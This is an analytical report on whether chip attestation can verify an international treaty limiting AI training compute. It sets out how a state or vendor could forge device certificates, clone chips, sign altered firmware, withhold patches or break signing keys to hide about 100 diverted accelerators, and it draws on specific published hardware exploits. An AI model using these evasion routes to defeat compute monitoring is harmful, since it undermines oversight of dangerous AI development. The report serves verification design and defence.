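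*Double Blind Evals* explicitly assumes that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer have too little incentive to collude. This is plausible for commercial users, since a vendor that certified fake chips for one cloud company would risk its business with all the others. But a government with power over both companies could consider a military advantage worth the lost sales.

A vendor on the verifier's side could also use cloning to frame the prover. A clone of a chip in a declared data centre could sign a report of forbidden firmware, and the signature would point to a machine that the prover admits to owning. An emulated device wouldn't work for this, since the prover never declared it. A state caught by a genuine report could also claim that the vendor had cloned its chip, and the report alone would not settle whether it had.

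### One hundred missing accelerators

Suppose a prover declares the data centre from Gloria Z's calculation, with 10,000 accelerators that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Inspectors have recorded the chips' certificates, and every chip must answer a nonce each day. The prover moves 100 accelerators to an undeclared building. The vendor, which has kept copies of those accelerators' secrets, supplies clones that run on a small server at the original site.

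The verifier sends out 10,000 nonces and receives 10,000 reports. Every certificate chain leads to the root key, every measurement matches and every identifier is on the inspectors' list. Meanwhile, at full speed, the hidden chips can perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations in 100 days and would reach 10²⁴, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, on day 116.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above that threshold and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations. One hundred hidden chips would pass the lower threshold in about 28 hours. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations. The hidden chips would reach that in less than 12 days.

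Real training is slower than this. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and at half their top speed the 100 chips would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁴ operations. That is also not a large amount by the standards of leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy the hidden chips for more than 15 months at full speed. They deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

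Just keeping the 100 chips together would also break the treaty, which forbids grouping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. *Article II* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, which lists the treaty's definitions, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second, so the hidden group is about six times the limit.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100 would cost roughly $3 million, which a state can easily afford. Forgery would be worthwhile because the treaty would track chips from the factory onwards, and chips that inspectors have counted can't disappear without an explanation. A vendor under its government's control might find it simpler to make extra chips and never record them, which would require no forgery. Attestation forgery is therefore mainly a way to divert chips that the verifier already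 knows about.

An emulated device would suit a prover who planned the diversion before the inspectors made their list. The vendor could certify 100 keys held in software, and the site could declare them along with 9,900 real chips. The diverted accelerators would never appear on any list. Once the list existed, new certificates would stand out, so the prover would want clones instead. A public log of certificates might also expose an emulated device, but a clone would add no new entry.

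The forger also needs false reports from processors. Accelerators of this kind often come eight to a server, so 100 of them fill about 13 servers, and the verifier will want reports from the processors in those servers too. If the prover left genuine processors running approved software, that software would look for accelerators that were no longer there. The false processor reports could come from another compelled vendor, or the prover could steal the keys of its own processors by a method like TEE.fail.

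### What a forged device cannot do

An emulated or cloned identity can sign attestations, but the laptop or small server behind it is far too slow to do the missing accelerator's work. The declared site has 99 per cent of its claimed capacity of 10¹⁹ operations per second. If it had to do work that would keep all 10,000 declared accelerators busy, it would finish late or not at all.

The prover could hide the gap by having the forged devices report that they were idle or under repair. A shortfall of 100 among 10,000 accelerators would probably not look strange on any one day, but the excuse would become less believable if the same 100 were always idle. The prover could also have the forged devices sign for work that real accelerators had done. If a verifier tested only a few chips at a time, the site could pass each test to a working accelerator and return the correct result under the forged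 device's signature.

To catch this, the verifier would have to test all the declared chips at the same time, with a task that needs their full speed or memory and a deadline too short for sharing. Even then, the measurement would have to be precise, because the gap in this example is only 1 per cent. Moving 1,000 accelerators would let the hidden group reach 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days, but it would leave a 10 per cent gap at the declared site, which would be much harder to explain away.

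## Could a vendor hide which firmware a chip is running?

A forged device replaces a chip with software, and the software can't do the missing chip's work. A vendor can avoid that weakness by keeping the chip and changing its firmware. The chip still runs at full speed, answers every nonce and passes any test of computing capacity. If the firmware is supposed to record each training run, an altered version could leave some runs out.

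A vendor could make the chip sign the version numbers and measurements of approved firmware while running something else. Or it could put a flaw in the approved firmware itself, in which case the report would be accurate. An inspector could expose a false report by copying the firmware out of the machine and comparing it with the approved version. Flawed firmware would match, so the inspector would have to find the flaw by studying the code.

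A vendor on the verifier's side could also use altered firmware, for instance to read the prover's model weights from inside the TEE. The prover would have to install the firmware first, but might do so if it arrived as a security update.

### The boot chain

The code in a chip's permanent memory loads firmware from flash memory. The machine's operator can overwrite flash memory, so the permanent code accepts only firmware signed by the vendor. Each piece of firmware then loads and checks the next.

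*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reconstructs this sequence for AMD's EPYC Milan, where the security processor starts up before the main cores:

1. The permanent code loads the bootloader, checks AMD's signature on it and reads its security version number.
2. The permanent code applies a one-way function to the chip's secret seed, 255 − v times for a bootloader at version v, and passes the result to the bootloader.
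3. The bootloader loads and checks the SEV firmware, which manages protected virtual machines. The hashing continues with the version number of the SEV firmware and then with that of the microcode, AMD's low-level code for the main cores.
4. The final result yields the chip's endorsement key, which the SEV firmware uses to sign attestation reports.

The permanent code therefore guarantees only the bootloader's version number. If AMD signed a malicious bootloader with an ordinary version number, that bootloader would receive the same intermediate seed as a legitimate one. It could compute the key for any version of the SEV firmware and microcode, and could load any code.

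Malicious SEV firmware could do nearly as much harm. The firmware calculates the hash of each virtual machine at launch and fills in the report, so it could write the approved hash for any program. A verifier that compiled the training software itself and computed the expected hash would still find that hash in the report.

Shen and Qin showed on real hardware that control of a lower layer gives control over which firmware loads above it. Milan's signature check covers the encrypted form of the firmware, so they could tamper with the decryption key without invalidating the signature. By trying about 2³² keys, which took a few minutes, they found one that turned the first decrypted instruction into a jump to their own code. Their replacement bootloader started the machine normally and accepted any SEV firmware they gave it.

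AMD limited this attack in 2021 by raising the bootloader's version number. The attack needs an old bootloader with the lowest version number. A chip running that bootloader derives only the keys for that number, so a verifier that requires a newer version rejects its reports.

Shen and Qin got around this limit by signing firmware themselves. They found an undocumented feature in the permanent code. If a certain group of fuses contains the hash of a public key, the chip accepts firmware signed with that key in place of AMD's. They could write to those fuses, so they could install their own key and sign firmware that has version number 255. The chip doesn't hash the seed before passing it to firmware with that number, so their firmware receives the seed itself.

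AMD already has the original signing key, so it would not need to touch the fuses. A single signed image numbered 255 could extract the seed from any Milan chip that ran it. Even if AMD had erased its copies of the chip secrets, it could recover them if a prover agreed to run the image.

### Hashes and version numbers

A vendor can hide altered firmware more easily if the attestation report doesn't include a hash of the firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) allots 384 bits to the measurement of the virtual machine but only 8 bits to each firmware component, which is enough for a number from 0 to 255 but too few for a hash.

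| TEE | Component | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine at launch | Hash |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Bootloader, security processor's operating system, SEV firmware, microcode | A version number for each |
| Intel SGX | Protected program | Hash |
| Intel SGX | Microcode | Version numbers |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Hashes |
| Intel TDX | TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines | Hash and version number |
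| Intel TDX | Microcode | Version numbers |
| NVIDIA H100 | Accelerator firmware and configuration | Hashes |

A state can check the hashes of the virtual machine or protected program by compiling the agreed source code. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how users verify TEE software, notes that this takes more time and expertise than most end users have, but a government would have both.

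An Intel attestation identifies microcode only by version numbers, although every other measurement on the chip depends on it. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel's security model trusts microcode as part of the processor. Microcode carries out the instructions that measure a protected program, so an altered version could return any hash.

NVIDIA's use of hashes helps, because two different firmware builds should give two different reports. But the verifier cannot compute the expected hashes itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100 from outside and found that most of its confidential-computing firmware is closed. A security processor on the accelerator validates NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware that controls the rest of the chip.

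Gu and colleagues could not establish from public sources which of two internal processors generates the attestation report, because NVIDIA names one in a talk and the other in its patents. If that processor ran altered firmware, it might be able to sign the approved hashes whatever the rest of the chip was running. Permanent code could guard against this by measuring the processor's firmware before giving the processor access to the signing key, but outsiders have to take NVIDIA's word for how that part of the chip works.

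### Two builds with the same report

Suppose AMD signs two builds of the SEV firmware for Milan and numbers both 24. Build A is the public release. Build B adds a routine that copies a protected virtual machine's memory to the host's operator. The verifier attests the same chip twice, once with each build, and compares the reports.

- The bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode numbers are 4, 24 and 219 in both reports. These are the minimum values that Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* gave customers after the 2025 flaw described below.
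- The chip derives its endorsement key from its seed and these numbers, so the key is the same, and one AMD certificate covers both builds.
- The virtual machine is the same, so its hash is the same.
- The report also has fields for the firmware's full release number, such as 1.55.29. The SEV firmware fills these in, so Build B can copy Build A's number.

The two reports differ only in the nonce, the signature, and an identifier that the firmware generates for each virtual machine. Build B's report is technically true, because AMD did number that build 24.

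In December 2025, AMD released Milan firmware to fix a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the bootloader's version number did not change in that release. AMD instead directs customers to a single bit in the attestation report's platform-state field. The firmware sets that bit, so it helps a verifier recognise an honest machine that has the fix, but a dishonest build could set it too.

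*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, describes two fields recently added to AMD's reports. They record which security fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can tell a machine that has applied a fix from one that merely runs newer firmware. The fields are useful against a careless operator, but they too don't help against whoever signs the firmware.

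Shen and Qin discuss a better design, in which the chip mixes a hash of the firmware into its key. Build B would then produce a different key from Build A, and AMD would have to certify that key separately. But this would rule out two things AMD's current design deliberately allows. AMD could no longer ship several releases under one number, and chips could no longer derive the keys of older versions, which they use to carry secrets across an update.

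### The microcode flaw of 2025

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that they could make AMD processors run microcode that AMD had never signed. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affected Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory.

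When a processor checks a microcode patch, it computes a short digest and compares it with the one in AMD's signature. AMD computed the digest with CMAC, a function meant for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct two different files with the same digest. Every Zen processor needs the same key for this check, so extracting it from one chip would make them all vulnerable.

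Google researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency, and had kept it until at least Zen 4. According to a later post by Solar Designer, which quotes their explanation, they could create a public key with the same digest as AMD's. They could also write a patch that matched a signature AMD had made for a different patch.

A demonstration patch changes the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returns 4. The patch also marks each result as invalid, so correctly written software would discard the number. An attacker could instead mark the results as valid, and a program that used them to generate encryption keys would produce keys the attacker could guess.

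Loading a patch requires administrator rights on the host machine, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines even from the host's administrator. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and acknowledged that it could compromise a protected virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity.

Someone on the mailing list asked how a virtual machine could trust its own attestation if the attacker controlled the microcode. Pointard (2025) replied that the signing key depends on the microcode version, so old microcode shouldn't be able to produce a signature that looks like it came from new microcode. Pointard added that this was a hope and that no information about it had turned up.

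Pointard's argument holds only once AMD has raised the version numbers, because a verifier can't reject the old ones until then. The security processor signs the report, which identifies the main cores' microcode only by number. A forged patch with the same number as a genuine one would leave the report unchanged, and the attacker would not need to steal any attestation key.

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a tampered patch. The full repair needs a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* warns that the operating system's package updates only the SEV firmware, which lets a repaired machine attest to the repair. On Milan, a verifier can confirm the repair by checking for SEV firmware version 24 or higher and microcode version 219 or higher.

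The repair stops outsiders from passing off their own microcode as AMD's, but repaired processors will still accept any patch AMD signs. AMD could therefore do on any Zen chip what Google's researchers did, without exploiting a flaw or breaking any cryptography. It could also give the patch whatever version number the verifier expects. Such a patch is technically feasible, since the researchers, who had no access to AMD's design documents, wrote one that changes how an instruction behaves.

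### Weakened updates

A vendor could send altered firmware to only one customer. Under AMD's scheme, that customer's report would look the same as everyone else's. Under NVIDIA's, the firmware hash would differ, so NVIDIA would have to add the new hash to its list of approved values, where other customers might notice it.

A verifier could not treat a private build as suspicious in itself, because vendors routinely distribute private builds. AMD gave its customers the fix for the microcode flaw 46 days before Google disclosed it. The public learned of the fix early only because ASUS mentioned it in the notes for a BIOS update in January 2025. Tavis Ormandy, one of the researchers who had reported the flaw, wrote at the time that he had not been allowed to see the patch until then.

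Withholding a fix is easier still, because the vendor doesn't need to write any deceptive code. Google reported the microcode flaw to AMD 131 days before disclosing it publicly. AMD released the fix for Milan and its successor, Genoa, in mid-December 2024, but its bulletin listed a target of April 2025 for Turin, the generation after Genoa. A government that learned of such a flaw during the wait could exploit machines whose reports showed the latest available version. A vendor could also give friendly customers the fix first, and the delay for others would look like ordinary slowness.

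Ordinary delays in patching and disclosure can last months. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked how quickly six motherboard makers released BIOS updates for six serious SGX vulnerabilities. On average, the makers took about 52 days after publication to cover half of their products. The fix for Milan's security processor came out in December 2025, but AMD did not publish its bulletin until August 2026. In between, anyone could have compared the old and new firmware to look for the flaw, while a verifier that relied on AMD's bulletins had no reason to demand the update.

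A third option is to put a subtle fault in a general release and call it a bug if anyone finds it. Random number generation would be a good place to hide one, because predictable numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know how the chip produced them. Accidental faults occur there too. AMD (2025) disclosed a failure in the instruction that supplies random seeds on its Zen 5 processors, and it scheduled some of the fixes for two months later. Nothing suggests that the failure was deliberate, but a vendor could ship a similar fault on purpose and explain it the same way.

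The vendor could also leave a vulnerable version on its list of current ones. Intel did this in 2022, without any apparent intent to deceive, when it was slow to downgrade the status of machines with two known SGX flaws. Van Schaik and colleagues registered one such server with Secret Network, a blockchain. Intel's service still rated the server as trustworthy, so the network accepted it, and the researchers extracted the secret seed that unlocks the network's private data. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept Intel's top rating for months after disclosure.

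In all four cases a verifier could do everything right and still accept the report. With a withheld patch or an outdated status, it would also be hard to prove later that the vendor had acted deliberately.

### Reference values, status and revocation

The three vendors have different ways of telling verifiers which hashes they have approved, which versions are current and which certificates they have revoked.

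Intel publishes signed data that its software uses to give each machine a status. In the older service that van Schaik and colleagues examined, the best status was TRUSTED. Lower statuses meant the customer needed to change the machine's settings or add protections in software, and GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE meant the machine had a known vulnerability and needed an update. Each customer decides which statuses to accept. PowerDVD, a program for playing films from disc, accepted out-of-date machines to avoid losing users, and the researchers used keys from such machines to help extract PowerDVD's decryption keys.

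AMD leaves more to the customer. It publishes a revocation list but gives the minimum safe versions in its security bulletins, so the verifier chooses a cut-off and compares the version numbers itself. NVIDIA supplies its approved hashes and revocations through online services.

Few of these values have an independent source. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* describes the same problem for Trusted Platform Modules, where nobody keeps a public registry of correct measurements and most manufacturers don't publish them. In the post's example, a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four operating system kernels and three start-up configurations has 72 valid combinations for each computer model.

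Organisations therefore record measurements from machines they trust. A verifier could do the same by buying servers of the declared model on the open market. For NVIDIA accelerators, this would reveal a firmware hash that appeared only at the prover's site, if the chip reported it accurately. It would reveal much less for AMD's firmware or Intel's microcode, because two different builds can have the same version number.

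A vendor on the verifier's side could misuse these services to make an honest prover look guilty. Besides revoking the certificates of genuine chips, it could delay the prover's firmware update and then declare the old version unsafe. The chips would correctly report the old version, and the prover would appear to have neglected its security. AMD's service could also withhold certificates for new firmware on particular chips, leaving the verifier with no AMD certificate for checking those chips' signatures.

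The prover could partly protect itself by saving every signed list and certificate it receives. These records would prove that the vendor had changed a chip's status, and when. They wouldn't show whether the vendor had a good reason for the change, since vendors often keep the details of a vulnerability secret until customers have installed the fix.

The two states could instead agree on the minimum versions themselves, with a deadline for each update. This would work best for AMD chips, because the version numbers are already in the report and the verifier can compare them without AMD's help. It would stop the vendor from changing a machine's status on its own, but the states would still depend on the vendor to tell them about new flaws and provide fixes.

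### What outside researchers can catch

The best counterargument is that many people examine widely used firmware, so a vendor that weakened it would risk exposure. Past discoveries partly support this. Google's researchers found the microcode flaw, and a Google team also audited Intel's TDX. According to SecurityWeek, the audit found a flaw that could let the machine's operator switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode while moving it between servers, after it had passed attestation and received its secrets.

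Researchers in a rival state have an even stronger motive to look. Shen and Qin, who found the undocumented fuse feature in an American processor, work at a Chinese state research institution. If AMD weakened a general release for the US government, it would have to assume that skilled people in China were reverse-engineering it.

This scrutiny covers only the builds that researchers can get. They study the public release, but a targeted build may exist only on the prover's machines, and a prover that benefits from it has no reason to share it. If the vendor is working for the verifier instead, the prover has a strong reason to compare its own copy with the public one, and could do so.

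Public scrutiny is also slow. AMD sold its first Zen processors in 2017, so its signature check used a published example key for about seven years before Google reported it. AMD disclosed the Milan decryption flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and Shen and Qin had to rediscover how it worked before they could exploit it. A deliberate flaw that went unreported for half of those seven years could last longer than the training run it was meant to hide.

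Repairing a flaw can also make later inspection harder. Before Google discovered this one, outsiders could not run their own microcode on Zen processors, which limited what they could learn. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk at the 39C3 security conference, Kollenda presented tools for writing and analysing microcode that rely on the same flaw. His team has to run them on machines without the fix, because AMD again controls which microcode runs on a fully repaired processor.

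Researchers who find a weakness rarely learn why it was there. Google's account gives no reason to think AMD chose the example key on purpose, but a deliberate choice would have left the same evidence. A state that found such a flaw in a rival's chips could demand a repair, but the repair would be another build signed by the same vendor.

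## Could a government compel a vendor to forge, or a thief do it instead?

A false device certificate or a second firmware build needs only the vendor's signature, which the vendor's equipment can produce in a fraction of a second. The vendor's government might order it to sign, or an intruder might steal the key or misuse the equipment that holds it. Breaking the vendor's signature scheme has been a third possibility to take seriously since December 2026. US agencies have warned that AI companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, and anyone who broke the scheme could sign as the vendor without entering its network.

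No public record shows a government ordering a chip vendor to certify a device that does not exist. The closest precedents concern phones, email and cloud storage.

### The 2016 order to Apple

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode. The order required Apple to stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter them electronically. iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed, so Pym suggested that Apple write and sign a software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone.

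A firmware build for one named chip would be very similar. Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of cases already before them. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help with surveillance, after weighing the company's connection to the case, the burden on it and the government's need for its help.

Apple asked Pym to withdraw the order. It argued that Congress had never given courts this power and that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to build the software. It also argued that the order violated the First Amendment because code is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Apple and added that a signature expresses Apple's approval of the code. That argument would be even stronger for a chip vendor, because a device certificate is a statement of fact, and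 a vendor that knowingly signed a false one would be lying.

The Justice Department replied that it could have demanded Apple's source code and signing key, but had thought Apple would object to that even more. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had offered another way into the phone. The government soon reported success, and Pym withdrew the order. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused to make Apple unlock a phone under the same Act. No appeals court ruled on either dispute.

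It is therefore unsettled whether a US court can make a company sign altered software for one device. The All Writs Act would be a poor tool for hiding American computing from a treaty partner, since the order would have to support an existing case, such as a search warrant. The government would have a better argument if it wanted a fake TEE to capture a foreign state's secrets, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a secret court order companies to give technical help with surveillance and not disclose it. It is an open question, at least publicly, whether that help could include certifying a fake chip.

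Apple could discuss its order publicly, and its chief executive published an open letter the same day. By contrast, a federal court order in 2013 required Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over, under seal, the private key that protected its customers' connections. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key on paper in tiny print, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He did so after two days and closed the company, but could not explain why until the court unsealed the papers that October. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government had the right to demand the key. The case still shows that a US court can force a company to surrender its private key in secret, and with a chip vendor's key the government could sign anything it wanted.

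### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. Apple received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that prevents Apple from reading users' iCloud data by keeping the encryption keys on their devices. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the government's first demand applied beyond Britain, and ministers withdrew it after Washington objected. Apple then challenged a narrower version.

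On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed the existence of the UK's technical capability notice to Apple. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that this ended almost two years of official refusal to acknowledge the notice. The judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Its contents remain unpublished, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026).

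The Act covers telecommunications operators and, among other things, lets ministers make them remove protection they applied themselves. Treating a chip vendor as an operator would be a stretch, and a certificate that deceives foreign inspectors doesn't remove anyone's encryption. A demand to help capture data from a TEE would come closer to fitting the Act. Recipients of a notice generally may not confirm that they have one. Newspapers reported Apple's notice within weeks, but official confirmation took longer than most training runs last. Apple could also protest by visibly withdrawing a product, but a vendor that certified a fake chip would have no product to withdraw.

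### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 allows agencies to compel communications companies, including makers of equipment and components, to use existing abilities or build new ones. The government may not require a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person doesn't count, provided it doesn't endanger other people's information.

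This limit would probably block a demand to weaken a firmware update for every customer. It would help much less against a demand for one false device certificate, because that would leave every real chip as secure as before. A vendor could instead rely on the provision that lets agencies ask companies to conceal covert operations, which excludes false or misleading statements. Disclosing a notice can bring up to five years in prison, although companies may publish how many they received over a period of at least six months.

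Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. It plausibly covers a demand that Huawei issue a false certificate, because it has no limit like Australia's and no exception for false statements. Huawei relied on an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, that the law doesn't authorise Beijing to make equipment companies install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected in 2019 that the opinion didn't address whether a Chinese company could refuse in practice. Clarke's argument is stronger, because the article's phrase "in accordance with the law" limits an agency only if a company can go to court and expect to win, and Huawei would also have to keep the dispute secret.

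American companies have more room to resist, but a Chinese verifier might give that little weight. It would see Lavabit's sealed order and the secret surveillance court, and it could not know about cases that remain sealed.

### Refusal and leaks

Vendors have a commercial reason to refuse, since they could lose foreign customers if the forgery were discovered. But their governments also have considerable leverage over them. Ansari describes the US restrictions of 2022 and 2023 on exports of advanced AI chips, which give Washington control over much of what NVIDIA can sell to China. A government that can grant or deny export licences worth billions of dollars may be able to get a vendor to sign a forged attestation without a law requiring it.

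Some companies cooperate without being ordered to. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged models to other governments. More than 120 countries bought its equipment. Many customers kept buying even after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying and Swiss journalists reported doubts about the machines soon afterwards. The full story came out only in 2020.

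Crypto AG is a strong counterexample to the claim that staff would soon expose a forgery. Its deception involved engineers, sales staff and thousands of machines. Certifying 100 fake chips would involve far fewer people, perhaps only those who run the signing service, and the government could classify the work so that anyone who talked risked prison. Leaks happen, and Edward Snowden's in 2013 exposed a great deal about American surveillance, but a leak about the chips would have to come before the hidden accelerators finished their work, which in the earlier example would take less than four months.

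### Signatures from intruders

Intruders have obtained forged signatures several times in other industries. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that browsers trusted to certify websites' identities. In the summer of 2011, an intruder reached its signing systems. The keys were stored in hardware security modules, but the modules were switched on and accepted the intruder's requests, so the intruder obtained signatures without extracting the keys.

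Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. About 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had checked the status of the Google certificate, which suggests somebody was using it to intercept Iranians' email. DigiNotar had found the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after Chrome warned an Iranian user that the certificate's key was not on its built-in list for Google's sites. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month, and its failure was one of the reasons browsers later adopted public logs of certificates.

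In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to sign login tokens, which tell an email service who is asking for access. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made Microsoft accept it for organisations too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the hackers reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the unusual access in its own logs. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

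In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into a chip vendor, NVIDIA, and released two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted certain old driver signatures for compatibility, and criminals soon used the keys to sign malware as NVIDIA. These keys were not used for attestation, and a vendor would presumably guard its root key much better. The keys that sign device certificates are harder to isolate, because vendors such as Intel issue certificates over the internet on request. An intruder who took control of that service would be in roughly the same position as the DigiNotar intruder.

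An attacker may not need to steal a signing key if it is weak enough to guess. In April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, wrote its own script to move 16 signing keys between hardware modules. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* explains that one line of the script cut eight keys to their first byte, leaving each one a number below 256. Mahadik's *eMudhra security incident* reports that the smallest was 4 and the largest 237. Anyone could have found these keys by trying every possibility, and could then have issued a certificate for any website.

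The flawed certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two audits before an outside researcher noticed the problem in October 2026. The company says the affected certificates had issued none of the publicly trusted certificates that websites use (Singh, 2026, *After certificate-key flaw, CERT-In flags fresh vulnerability in eMudhra*). For a treaty, the worrying part is that the audits missed the flaw. The auditors were not required to test the keys' strength, and a vendor that deliberately weakened a key could blame a script.

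### AI and the warnings of December 2026

AI makes intrusion easier. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC, the national cybersecurity agency, warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. US agencies expect capabilities that now belong to a few American companies to spread to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Easier intrusion weakens the assumption that only a handful of states could steal a vendor's signing keys, though no published estimate shows how much it raises the risk to those keys.

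The recent warnings about cryptography could matter more. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems. The NSA told operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that the NSA's guidance also covers firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which attestation depends on.

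The following day NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reaffirmed its confidence in the new algorithms after reviewing research from Anthropic. That research, published on 30 November, concerns the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography and is separate from the undisclosed discoveries. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards but gave no dates. The NCSC advised a measured approach and kept its 1 January 2031 deadline for the highest-priority work.

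Most outsiders who have tried to work out which algorithm is at risk suspect P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography that is secure only if nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that the larger curve P-384 might be good enough for now. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA, an older scheme, where compatibility requires it. The NSA made no such allowance for P-256, which was supposed to be stronger.

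The browser companies have already acted on this suspicion. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says Chrome intends to reject P-256 certificate authority keys from 15 March 2027. Mozilla's engineers go further in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. They have no inside information, but assume that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely deployed scheme.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, so its absence from the approved list is not new. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi says that none of these steps indicates a practical break today. On the evidence, P-256 is probably weaker than its designers intended, and nobody outside a small circle knows by how much.

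If P-256 turned out to be breakable at a price a state could pay, Intel's attestations would be the first that could no longer be trusted. Intel's published specification uses P-256 at every level of the SGX certificate chain, from the root key to the key that represents the chip, and TDX relies on the same chain. AMD uses 4,096-bit RSA at the top of its chain and P-384 in its chips, and NVIDIA uses P-384.

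An attacker would calculate Intel's root private key from the public key in Intel's public root certificate, then certify as many emulated devices as it wanted. Revocation would not help much, because Intel's revocation lists and security-version data depend on signatures from the same chain. The attacker could forge those too and supply them to any verifier that accepted local copies. Verifiers would have to stop trusting the old root, and Intel would have to set up a new chain with stronger keys.

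Cost determines which key an attacker would target. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a Trusted Platform Module costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so stealing one chip's key is cheaper if breaking P-256 costs more than that. But a thief has to repeat the extraction for each chip, while a broken root key would cover every chip Intel has certified or ever could. A state might sensibly spend many millions of dollars to break the root key.

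A break would also let China forge Intel reports as easily as the United States could, and neither would need to compel Intel or steal its keys. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weakness and kept it secret, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer. If the NSA did know, the US government could have forged Intel's signature without asking Intel.

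### What each forger gains

The same signing key would serve a vendor's home state differently as prover and as verifier.

| Forger | What it would forge | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's home state, as prover | Devices or firmware reports at its own sites | Hidden training on chips it has declared |
| Another prover, with a stolen or broken key | The same, until someone replaces the key | Hidden training on foreign chips |
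| Vendor's home state, as verifier | A fake TEE that receives the rival's secrets | Model weights, training data or code |
| Vendor's home state, as verifier | A clone's report of forbidden firmware | A pretext for sanctions or for leaving the agreement |
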